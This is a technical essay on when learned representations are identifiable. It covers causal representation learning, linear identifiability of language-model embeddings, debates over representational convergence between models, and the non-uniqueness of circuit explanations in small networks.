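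An intervention on smiling distinguishes the models. Once the coin determines who smiles, smiling is independent of happiness, but *e*, which is smiling minus happiness, depends on happiness. In the rival model, the photographer would have created a dependence between the latents, but a perfect intervention can only remove dependences.

Squires and colleagues prove the general version for linear mixing and linear causal relations. With a baseline dataset and one perfect intervention on each latent, the analyst can identify the latents up to order and scale, and can also identify the causal graph. In the worst case, all of these interventions are necessary. The analyst doesn't have to know which latent each experiment changed, because she can infer it from the data. She inverts the covariance matrix of each dataset and subtracts the baseline's inverse. The rank of the difference is the number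 of independent directions in which the two inverses differ. It is one if the experiment changed a latent that no other latent causes, and two otherwise. She can therefore find the latents at the top of the causal graph first and work down.

Soft interventions give weaker guarantees. Suppose the photographer's request weakens the link from happiness to smiling from 1 to 0.5. For the rival variable smile + 3 × happiness, the same request weakens the link from 4 to 3.5, which is also a legitimate soft intervention. The analyst cannot tell from the data which variable she changed. The analyst can recover the causal order of the latents, but not which links are direct, and each recovered latent may be mixed with its own causes. In this example, the analyst can recover happiness up to scale because nothing in the model causes it. If happiness depended on sleep, the recovered variable might be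 a blend of the two.

*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result for perfect interventions to models with more latent variables than measured ones. One perfect intervention per latent variable still suffices if the noise is non-Gaussian, but the analyst has to use higher-order cumulants because covariances alone are not enough.

All of these results assume linear mixing. The requirements are stricter when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function and the causal relations have no particular form. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* lists the nonparametric theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues under designs with two interventions per latent, where the researcher knows which pairs of datasets share a target. Ten latents would therefore require twenty interventional datasets and a record of which ones form pairs.

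### What stays the same between datasets

The same paper argues that these theorems rely largely on something simpler than causation, namely that the distribution of some quantity stays the same. When the photographer tells people whether to smile, the distribution of happiness among her sitters does not change. An algorithm can therefore search for a quantity with the same distribution before and after she starts giving instructions. It must also keep enough information to reconstruct the pictures, because a quantity that is always zero would pass the first test. The paper derives 30 earlier identification results from these two requirements.

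The invariance can take other forms. If two cameras photograph the same sitter at the same moment with different exposures, her happiness is the same in both pictures but the brightness differs. In a video, the rule for how a latent changes from one frame to the next may stay the same. Neither example requires anyone to manipulate happiness. In a synthetic experiment, methods designed for interventions recovered the latents from changes that were not valid interventions, as long as the right distributions stayed the same. Recovering the graph of causes and effects still requires causal assumptions.

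An invariance alone gives only block identifiability. Both cameras also record the same sitter's age, hair and clothes, so happiness may still be mixed with age. To isolate happiness, the researcher needs further pairs that she knows differ in age but not in happiness.

The theorem also requires that any quantity that depends on a latent outside the block break the invariance. The smiling example violates this condition. Suppose that happiness and *e* are Gaussian with variance 1, and that the photographer's instructions make smiling an independent Gaussian variable with variance 1 (she asks for degrees of smile, not just a smile or none). Happiness has the same distribution before and after the instructions, but so does smile − ½ × happiness, whose variance is 1.25 both times. An algorithm that only looks for an unchanged distribution could choose either. Linear theorems avoid this problem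 by using more of the data, such as the relations between latents in several experiments.

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* derives a nonparametric result in which one imperfect intervention per latent is enough to identify the latents, while Squires and colleagues show that one is not enough in linear models. The two results are compatible because the first assumes the condition above, which the linear Gaussian example breaks. The first result needs fewer experiments only because it makes a stronger assumption about what each experiment changes.

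| Assumption | What is recovered | Ambiguity left | Who would have to supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label shifts the means and spreads of latents that are independent given the label | Each latent | Order and a separate transformation of each | Someone who records enough varied labels and can defend the independence |
| The same, but the latents are Gaussian and only their means shift | The latents as a group | Linear mixing, including rotations | The same person |
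| Gaussian mixture latents and piecewise linear mixing | The distribution of the latents, and the mixing function under stronger conditions | Linear mixing and shifts, or only order, scale and shift under stronger conditions | The model's designer, if the world also has this form |
| Enough pure children for each latent, in linear models | Each latent, and often the causal graph | Order and scale | An expert who knows what each measurement depends on |
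| One perfect intervention per latent, with linear mixing | Each latent and the causal graph | Order and scale | An experimenter with precise control over every latent |
| One soft intervention per latent, with linear mixing | The causal order | Each latent may include its causes | An experimenter with selective but weaker control |
| Two interventions per latent with matched targets, and unrestricted smooth mixing | Each latent | Order and a separate transformation of each | An experimenter who knows which datasets share a target |
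| A known invariance between datasets | A block of latents | Any mixing inside the block | Someone who knows what the datasets have in common |

### Photographs and text that nobody collected as an experiment

Large collections of images and text mostly record what people happened to photograph or write, but they contain many auxiliary variables, such as dates, captions, authors and websites. If a collection depended on 10,000 latents with varying means and variances, an iVAE would need 20,001 sufficiently different label values. That may be achievable, since the web has more sites than that. It is harder to meet the requirement that the latents be independent given the label. For example, pain, fear and honesty can still depend on one another among posts from the same hospital forum.

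Injectivity of the mixing function is also a strong assumption. It implies that we could tell how happy a sitter is from a picture of her without noise. But a happy woman and an unhappy one who hides it well can look exactly alike. In that case the latents in the theorem describe what is visible in the picture, not her actual happiness. The nonparametric causal results make a similar assumption. This limitation matters for the pointers problem because people's goals often concern things that leave no trace in the data, like the unreported genocide in Wentworth's example.

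Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems*, warn against confusing differences between data sources with the interventions that causal theorems need. They imagine hospitals in two countries that record the brain activity of epilepsy patients. The patients sleep differently in the two countries, and the hospitals test different drugs. Choosing a drug is an intervention, but switching countries is a change of setting, which can alter several mechanisms at once without anyone setting the variables' values. Income may also affect sleep and the choice of drug without being one of the latent variables, and most other theorems exclude such hidden common causes.

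Li and colleagues allow them, along with arbitrary combinations of interventions and settings. They also don't require every latent to be separated from every other, since a researcher might need to separate sleep from the drug but not the drug from its effect on seizures. But their method needs the causal graph of the latents as an input. A doctor could draw much of that graph for sleep and seizures, but nobody could draw one for all the variables behind the web's text.

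Some ordinary data nearly meet an invariance assumption. Consecutive video frames usually show the same people in the same mood, and two translations of a novel have the same plot. Image editing can also create artificial interventions, such as changing a photograph's colours while keeping its content. These methods seem best suited to separating style from content. They help much less with happiness, which nobody can edit in a photograph without also editing its outward signs. Next-token predictors have a different kind of structure, which gives them a linear uniqueness result that requires no assumptions about how the world produced the text.

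### What a test can reveal

A researcher who has more data than a theorem requires can test some of its assumptions. For example, a two-latent iVAE that fits five occasions must also fit the sixth, and it may fail if happiness and brightness are not independent there. Squires and colleagues describe a test for the assumption that each intervention changes only one latent's mechanism. In cell biology, for instance, each experiment might expose cells to a different small molecule. If a molecule changed only one mechanism, the difference between the inverse covariance matrices would have rank at most two. A higher rank would show that the assumptions are wrong, perhaps because the molecule had several effects. Squires and colleagues suggest that biologists could use the test to filter out less selective molecules.

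Violations of other assumptions leave no such evidence. Suppose again that the photographer weakens the link between happiness and smiling from 1 to 0.5, but an analyst believes that she removed it. He can define a new variable, smile − ½ × happiness, which depends on happiness before the intervention but not afterwards, as a perfect intervention requires. The model fits, so he concludes from the theorem that his latents are unique up to order and scale, but the variable he calls smiling is wrong. More portraits would only make him more confident, and he would have to ask the photographer what she did to discover the error.

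A good fit can therefore confirm neither the assumptions about labels and interventions nor the restrictions on the mixing function in the previous section. Anyone who applies an identifiability theorem has to justify its assumptions with knowledge from outside the data, such as the design of an experiment or an expert's account of the measurements. This can still be progress, because people often know more about how a dataset was produced than about the latents themselves.

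### How much data the theorems need

Identifiability theorems assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the observations exactly, which would take infinite data. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives guarantees for finite samples when the mixing and the causal relations are linear. It also requires fewer experiments, because each experiment holds many latents constant at once, and the analyst doesn't need to know which ones. If each experiment changed only a single latent, the worst case would require one intervention per latent.

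For every pair of latents, at least one experiment must fix the first and not the second, and another must do the reverse. The number of experiments needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of latents. For example, 13 experiments and a baseline could be enough for 1,000 latents. There are 1,716 ways to choose six experiments out of 13, so each latent can have its own set of six in which it is fixed.

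The method isolates each latent by elimination. For example, if the latents are happiness, brightness and age, and each changes the measurements in its own direction, an experiment that fixes brightness leaves variation in the happiness and age directions. One that fixes age leaves variation in the happiness and brightness directions. The two experiments share only the happiness direction. The method also uses the dimensions of such overlaps to work out which latents each experiment fixed. To recover the causal graph, it compares baseline data at two noise levels, between which each latent's noise must change by a different ratio.

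With *n* samples in total, *p* measurements and at most *r* latents free to vary in any experiment, the average error in the estimated mixing function is, with high probability, at most proportional to

√(r log(pn) / n)

Roughly four times as much data therefore halves the error. In the only earlier bound that Lee and colleagues know of for this kind of model, the guaranteed error shrank with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it took sixteen times as much data. The causal graph is harder to recover. The guarantee covers only links stronger than about √(d² log(pn) / n), where *d* is the number of latents, so doubling the number of latents requires about four times as much data. The latents must also affect the measurements in sufficiently different ways.

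These results are encouraging for a laboratory that can switch off several genes at once, one of the applications Lee and colleagues suggest, but they are less useful to someone with a collection of photographs. In the example with 13 experiments, each would have to hold nearly half of the 1,000 latents exactly constant, and the measurements would have to be noise-free.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Jiang, 2026) proposes that, for nonlinear mixing with auxiliary variables, the sample size needed grows in proportion to the number of latents and to the inverse square of the permitted error. This bound deserves caution because it measures how useful the labels are by how much the latents' distribution differs between them, and requires only that this difference is not zero. Labels that shift only the means of Gaussian latents meet that requirement, but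 Khemakhem and colleagues proved that such labels do not rule out rotations of the latents.

Jiang's own experiments also did not show the predicted benefit of more data. According to the theory, a thousand times as much data should reduce the error by a factor of about 32. In the first configuration where the error fell at all, the measured trend implies that the same increase would reduce it by about 1 per cent. Jiang attributes the gap to the difficulty of training neural networks rather than to the theory. If that is right, training may not find the latents that an identifiability theorem describes, even when the theorem is correct and there is ample data.

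## Do two language models that predict alike share internal variables?

The theorems in the previous section require labels, interventions or other knowledge about where the data came from. Language models have a weaker kind of uniqueness that requires none of this, because it follows from how they turn their last internal vector into a prediction.

A language model reads a piece of text, the context *x*, and gives a probability to every token *y* that could come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The network first turns the context into a list of M numbers, called the *embedding* f(x). The model also stores a list of M numbers for each token, called its *unembedding* g(y). The score of a token is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

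p(y | x) = exp[f(x)·g(y)] / Σ exp[f(x)·g(y′)]

The sum runs over all tokens y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) point out in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that GPT-2, GPT-3 and many image classifiers have this form. They prove that if two such models make the same predictions, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map.

### A proof in three lines

Suppose that two models give every token the same probability in every context. The first has embeddings f and unembeddings g, the second has f̃ and g̃, and all of these vectors have M entries. Choose a reference token y₀ and take the logarithm of p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x). The denominators cancel, so

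[g(y) − g(y₀)]·f(x) = [g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)]·f̃(x)

Now choose M other tokens. Put their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model with L̃. The M equations become

Lᵀ f(x) = L̃ᵀ f̃(x)

If both matrices are invertible, then

f̃(x) = A f(x), where A = (L̃ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ

The matrix A doesn't depend on the context, so one linear map relates the embeddings of every possible text.

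The *diversity condition* requires that some choice of M + 1 tokens make both matrices invertible. Language models usually have plenty of tokens for this. The smallest GPT-2 has 768-entry embeddings and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and random starting weights make it very unlikely that the difference vectors span fewer than 768 dimensions. But a classifier with ten classes and 64-entry embeddings cannot meet the condition, because it would need at least 65 classes.

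This theorem assumes nothing about how people produce text. But as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) emphasises, the theorem relates two learned representations to each other, not to the true latents, so it gives the weaker form of uniqueness described in the first section.

### What survives the linear map

The remaining ambiguity is the linear mixing in the table of the first section. It does little harm to a *probe*, a simple function, usually linear, that an engineer trains to read a concept's value from a network's internal activations. If a probe with weights *w* and constant *b* reads happiness from the first model, then

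w·f(x) + b = [(A⁻¹)ᵀ w]·f̃(x) + b

so a linear probe on the second model gives the same reading for every text, including the same mistakes. An engineer who has both models can calculate A from their unembeddings and convert the probe without training it again.

The map does not preserve individual coordinates, lengths or angles. Suppose the first model's embedding has two entries, the writer's happiness and the text's formality. Let A be the *shear* that turns (a, b) into (a + b, b). The first entry of the second model's embedding is then happiness plus formality.

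| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the writer is one unit happier | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Change when the text is one unit more formal | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Angle between these two directions | 90° | 45° |
| Probe that reads happiness | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Probe that reads formality | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The directions for the two concepts are perpendicular in the first model and 45 degrees apart in the second, although the models make identical predictions. An engineer therefore can't tell from the angle between two concepts' directions whether the concepts are related.

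After the shear, the direction used to read a concept can also differ from the direction that changes only that concept. Suppose the engineer tries to make the output happier by adding the happiness probe's weights to the embedding. In the first model, this adds one unit of happiness and leaves formality unchanged. In the second, the probe's weights are (1, −1), and adding them raises happiness by two units and lowers formality by one. To change only happiness in the second model, she has to add (1, 0) instead.

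The two models can differ even in which texts are most alike. If one text is 1.2 units happier than a given text and another is 1 unit more formal, the more formal one is closer to it in the first model. In the second model, the more formal text is about 1.41 units away, so the happier one is closer.

The predictions cannot determine A, but the training procedure might. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are each a single matrix. Under an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the starting weights determine how far the final representation is stretched in different directions. Independent runs therefore produce different distances between represented inputs, however much data they have. If training also penalises large weights, all the best solutions have the same distances, so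 this common practice could remove an ambiguity that data cannot. However, several of the theory's predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested networks that did not meet its assumptions.

### Models of different sizes

Roeder and colleagues' proof requires both models to have embeddings of the same length, which two language models from different developers rarely have. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement and the diversity condition.

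Suppose a model's embedding has three entries, but the third entry of every unembedding is zero. The third entry of the embedding then has no effect on the predictions, so it can contain anything, such as the length of the text or the square of the first entry. A smaller model with only the first two entries would make exactly the same predictions. But if the third entry is the square of the first, no linear map turns the smaller model's embeddings into the larger model's.

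Marconato and colleagues therefore project the embeddings and unembeddings onto the subspaces that contribute to the dot products. They call the number of remaining dimensions the model's *effective complexity*. Two models make the same predictions if and only if they have the same effective complexity and invertible linear maps relate their remaining parts. A probe can still succeed on the part that was removed. For example, it might read the length of the text perfectly from the third entry, even though an equivalent model does not encode the length.

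The paper then examines which linear patterns all equivalent models must share. When a text is followed by a question such as "Is the text written in English?", the model assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no" as the next token. In some models, a linear function of the embedding of the text alone gives the same odds, so an engineer can read off the answer without adding the question. This happens when the model has a stronger property called *relational linearity*. Roughly, the embedding of the text and question together is a fixed matrix times the embedding of the text alone, plus a constant, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers.

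By the all-or-none theorem, if one model has relational linearity for a question, so does every model with the same predictions, provided that the property involves only the parts of the embeddings and unembeddings that affect predictions. Each of these models then also has a linear probe for the question, which could be, for example, "Is the writer happy?" But the probe reproduces the model's answer, which may be wrong in all of them.

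The theorem also helps explain why the difference between the word vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the part of the vectors that affects predictions, the differences are parallel exactly when the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. This relationship depends only on the predictions, so equivalent models must share it.

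Outside that part, equivalent models can differ arbitrarily. Yet researchers regularly see parallel differences when they plot the whole vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in the models people build, or that training makes some of the equivalent models more likely than others. In either case, real networks seem to be more alike than equal predictions alone would require.

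Their theorem still requires both models to use the same vocabulary and make exactly equal predictions, which two trained models never quite do. The softmax gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability, but some sequences never occur in real text, so no model of this form can match real text exactly.

### Nearly equal predictions

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can make nearly equal predictions without their embeddings being nearly linearly related, at least if closeness means a small *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average difference between the log-probabilities that the two models give to the next token, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is the natural measure to try because ordinary training reduces the KL divergence between the data and the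 model.

The construction rearranges the tokens. A small version has four words and embeddings in a plane, and every unembedding has length ρ.

| Word | Direction in the first model | Direction in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| glad | north | north |
| pleased | east | south |
| sad | south | east |
| angry | west | west |

Suppose that each context calls for one of these words, and that the context's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as that word's vector. When the context calls for "glad", the first model gives "glad" a score of ρ, "pleased" and "angry" a score of 0, and "sad" a score of −ρ. The second model swaps the scores of "pleased" and "sad". With ρ = 3, both models give "glad" a probability of 91 per cent, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.13. With ρ = 10, both give it 99.99 per cent, and the divergence is about 0.0005. The models disagree only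 about which wrong word is least likely, and at ρ = 10 this has almost no effect on the average.

The embeddings haven't moved while ρ grew, and no linear map relates the two models' embeddings. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, but "glad" and "sad" are opposite in the first model and perpendicular in the second. A linear probe for pleasant feelings can work in the first model, because a straight line separates the contexts for "glad" and "pleased" from those for "sad" and "angry". No straight line can do so in the second model, because the pleasant words lie north and south and the unpleasant ones lie east and west. Only the first model represents pleasantness linearly, although the two models' predictions are almost the same.

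Nielsen and colleagues prove the result for embeddings with any number of entries M, provided the model has at least M + 1 possible outputs. In their simulation, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when the embeddings are linearly related and 0 when they are unrelated, never rose above 0.001.

The argument is weaker for language models because it needs contexts with almost no doubt about the next token. Suppose we add a context in which "glad" and "pleased" are equally likely and the other two words are improbable. The first model can place this context's embedding to the north-east, but no position works in the second model. To give "glad" and "pleased" equal scores there, the embedding must lie on the line from west to east, where either "sad" or "angry" scores at least as high. A context with several plausible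 continuations therefore restricts where the words can go. Nielsen and colleagues note that often only a few next tokens are plausible, but language also contains many contexts like "I feel". The danger is therefore probably greater for image classifiers, where most pictures have one correct label.

The effect did appear in trained image classifiers. Researchers trained a standard network twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using embeddings of only two entries so that they could plot them. The cluster of trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The two networks had almost the same loss on test images (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

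However, these two networks were not close in KL divergence (about 1.1), so they illustrate how clusters can swap positions but are not an example of the theorem. They do show that similar test scores don't guarantee similar embeddings. Ten classes in two dimensions are also unusually cramped, so the clusters have far fewer ways to sit beside one another than in a language model's embedding.

### A distance that does guarantee similarity

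KL divergence misses the difference between the models because it gives almost no weight to improbable tokens. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define the *log-likelihood variance distance*, which compares log-probabilities directly. For each output, it rescales the log-probabilities in each model and measures how much the difference between the two models varies across inputs. It does something similar for each input across outputs, and the distance is the largest result. In the four-word example, the score of "sad" in a context for "glad" is 0 in one model and −ρ in the other, and the distance counts this difference in full however improbable the word is. In their simulation, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero.

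If this distance is at most ε, and some conditions similar to diversity hold, then the dissimilarity between the two representations is at most

2Mε

on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the first bound of its kind that they know of, but for a large model it is very demanding. With M = 768, it says nothing unless ε is below about 0.00065. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for the bound to tell us anything even with M = 2, and Nielsen and colleagues don't consider it tight.

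Trained networks may have more similar representations than the bound suggests. One study trained small networks to sort points in a plane into classes, with twenty random seeds for each width from 16 to 256 units per layer. Wider networks learned distributions that were closer in the new distance, with less variation between seeds, and their representations were also more alike. Roeder and colleagues had earlier found, in a model that predicts one part of a photograph from another, that linear similarity between runs increased with more training data and as they widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units. Larger networks may therefore settle on similar representations even though the loss doesn't require it. These were small networks on simple tasks, though, and the theorem about KL divergence applies to networks of any size.

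### Are large models becoming more alike?

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024. Their *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* is that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared on both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models.

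None of the theorems above predicts this result. They compare models that assign probabilities to the same outputs, which a vision model and a language model do not. Even two language models with identical predictions can have different nearest neighbours for the same text, as the shear example showed. If the convergence is real, it must come from the data, the architecture or the training.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores increase with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more agreement by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what shuffled pairs produce. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction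 reduced the correlation with language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for a score that compares all the distances between items at once. For a score based on shared neighbours, the correlation hardly changed, staying near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on a common geometry.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted even the evidence from shared neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two models may pick the same neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the average overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent. For a photograph of a car, a vision model might now find another car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of models of the same kind did not show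 this drop. The overlap between vision and language models also stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, so the models seem to share broad categories. Among more recent language models, the link between ability and overlap levelled off.

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Comparing ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much finer test than comparing ten out of 1,024, so some of the fall in overlap reflects the change of scale. They also object to Gröger and colleagues' correction, which adjusts the best score over all pairs of layers, because the score expected by chance can rise faster with model size than the measured score. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of the network,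 the trend stayed positive. They consider it an open question whether models converge on a global geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also looked for global structure. It compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items, and found that these too become more alike in better models. But a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of what the trees had in common. The trees therefore add little to the evidence from neighbours.

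Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similar patterns may be accidental correlations unless we have an independent account of what determines a representation's content.

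Shared broad categories are encouraging for someone trying to find a representation of happiness in a model, but they aren't enough. Two models could both group texts about emotions together but arrange them differently within the group. Text by a contented writer and text by one who only sounds cheerful could then be far apart in one model and close together in the other. A goal defined in terms of happiness would depend on such distinctions. However, a low score on a test that compares distances doesn't rule out a shared linear structure. Two models related by the shear have different geometries, but every linear probe for one can be converted into an equivalent probe for the other.

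### Embeddings as mixtures of concepts

A preprint from January 2026 makes a more direct claim about human concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, treat concepts such as topic, tense and sentiment as discrete latent variables z₁, z₂ and so on, which generate both the context and the next token. They argue that the embedding is approximately a linear mixture of the *log-posteriors* of these concepts, which are the logarithms of how probable the context makes each value:

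f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …] + b

Each entry in the brackets is a list of log probabilities, one for each possible value of the concept. If the text so far makes it 90 per cent probable that the writer is happy, the list for happiness contains log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for "happy" and log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for "not happy". If the claim is right, the embedding contains the information needed for a pointer, and only the mixing remains to be undone. The claim also allows concepts that depend on one another, such as happiness and smiling, which the iVAE excluded.

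The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the context affects the next token only through the concepts. If a text breaks off in the middle of a rare surname, some concept has to record which surname it is, so the concepts must include many variables that nobody would call human concepts. Liu and colleagues also assume the diversity condition and two other conditions.

One of these is that the context leaves almost no uncertainty about any of the concepts. This is plausible for the language of a text or the tense of a verb, but much less so for the writer's mood, which is often unclear from a few lines of text.

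The other condition is harder to accept. Any two next tokens must give nearly the same information about the concepts, and increasingly so as the uncertainty in the context shrinks. Suppose that seeing "glad" makes it 90 per cent probable that the writer is happy, and seeing "sad" makes it 10 per cent probable. On the theorem's scale, the two tokens differ by at least 0.8. If the context leaves an uncertainty of 0.01 nats, the condition requires the difference to be much smaller than about 0.22. Liu and colleagues defend the condition by arguing that each token involves only a few concepts and each concept involves many tokens. But if every token gave almost the same information about the concepts, the concepts would hardly help to predict the next token, and training would do little to make a language model represent them.

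Even if the formula holds, it doesn't identify the concepts, because A is unknown, like the mixing matrix in factor analysis, and there may be more concepts than embedding dimensions. Liu and colleagues call the unmixing problem ill-posed and narrow it by assuming, much as sparse autoencoders do, that only a few concepts are active in any one context. They acknowledge that several sparse solutions may still fit equally well. They report better results than sparse autoencoders in several families of language models, including on a task that covers 113 datasets. These results are a reason to try the method, but it could work well even if the theorem behind it assumes too much.

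A successful unmixing would still give only an estimate of the writer's happiness based on the text, but people's goals are usually about the happiness itself, as in Wentworth's example.

### The layers before the last

All the theorems in this section concern the final embedding, the vector that the model multiplies with the unembeddings. They don't guarantee anything about earlier layers. The layers above them form a nonlinear network, so one model could scramble an earlier layer in a complicated way and undo the scrambling later, as in the rival models of portraits. Nielsen and colleagues say that finding conditions that make intermediate layers identifiable is still an open problem.

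Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, using the last layer and three earlier ones. The models' last layers were much more strongly related by linear maps than their earlier layers. This fits the theorem but isn't a strict test of it, because the four models differ in size and don't make identical predictions. Other researchers have found relational linearity in the hidden layers of language models, where no theorem requires it. Only experiments on a particular network can therefore show whether a concept has a usable location in those layers.

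## Inside one trained network, does a concept have a single location?

Even in a single trained network, a search for a concept may return several answers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations and check each one.

Their main example is a network that computes XOR, a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. To explain the network, a researcher has to name the simpler gates it combines and the neurons that compute them. For instance, the network might compute whether at least one input is 1 (an OR gate) and whether the inputs are not both 1 (a NAND gate), then output 1 if both conditions hold.

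### Eighty-five circuits for one gate

Some researchers look first for a *circuit*, a part of the network that produces the right outputs on its own, and then work out what its neurons do. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in every way that agreed with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 consistent assignments on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

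Part of this abundance comes from turning continuous activations into zeros and ones. In the paper's second XOR network, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. The neuron is a NOR gate (on only when both inputs are 0) if activations above 0.321 count as "on", but a NAND gate (off only when both inputs are 1) if the cutoff is −0.003. Both readings fit the activations and lead to complete explanations of the network.

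### Swapping activations between two runs

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that play the part of its variables. They test a candidate by intervening on the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give an example with four binary inputs. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and outputs "yes" if the two checks have the same result. In the network, two neurons compute

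ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

These are equal only when the first two inputs match, so together they are a candidate for the algorithm's first variable.

To test them, a researcher runs the network on a *source* input, such as 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first two inputs differ, and records the two activations. She then runs it on a *base* input, such as 1, 1, 0, 1, but replaces the two activations with the recorded ones. The base input normally produces "no", because the first pair matches and the second doesn't. After the replacement, the network should behave as if neither pair matched and output "yes".

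This operation is an *interchange intervention*. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap. If it is 100 per cent for every variable, the algorithm and the network are causally aligned. This test is stricter than checking that activations correlate with a variable, because the activations must also affect the network's output in the same way that the variable affects the algorithm's output.

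Méloux and colleagues applied this test to their first XOR network with two candidate algorithms. Both achieved perfect accuracy in 159 different ways.

| What the researcher has | What she looks for | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| The network | A circuit that computes XOR | 85 circuits |
| One of these circuits | Gates that fit its neurons | About 536 assignments on average |
| The network and two candidate algorithms | The algorithm that the network uses | Both passed perfectly |
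| The network and these two algorithms | The neurons that carry their variables | 159 perfect mappings in total |

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to keep the search manageable.

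Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for large models, which must learn a great deal but also have far more capacity. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These experiments show that an explanation can pass current tests without being unique, but they cannot show how many explanations a language model has, because nobody can enumerate them.

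### Copies of the same variable

Some of these explanations partly agree. In the second XOR network, the researchers tested 56 formulas for XOR and found four that passed the swapping test, with twelve mappings in total. All twelve mappings place AND (whether both inputs are 1) or its negation in the same first-layer neuron. The other two first-layer neurons each carry a copy of OR (whether at least one input is 1) or its negation, and each mapping uses one or both of them. The formulas differ mainly in how they combine these gates.

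The interventions also settled the earlier question about the cutoff. The neuron that could be either NOR or NAND appears in ten of the twelve mappings, always as OR or its negation. This suggests that the problem is less difficult for someone who can intervene than the huge number of circuit interpretations implies, although the test that produced those interpretations also ran each circuit without the rest of the network.

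Redundant copies raise a separate difficulty, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a tiny system. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

If a researcher deletes B, A still produces the right output, and vice versa. A alone, B alone, and the two together are therefore all faithful circuits. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and because the system is symmetric, no reasonable notion of simplicity can break the tie.

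More interventions can show which circuit is right. Suppose she sets A to 1 while X is 0. The output becomes 1, which refutes the belief that only B matters. Setting B to 1 instead refutes the belief that only A matters, so only the circuit with both nodes fits. The paper calls this kind of redundancy *overdetermination*, because each pathway is enough to produce the behaviour by itself. It recommends richer interventions, but acknowledges that nobody knows in advance which ones will separate the pathways of a large network, particularly if some pathways operate only in certain contexts.

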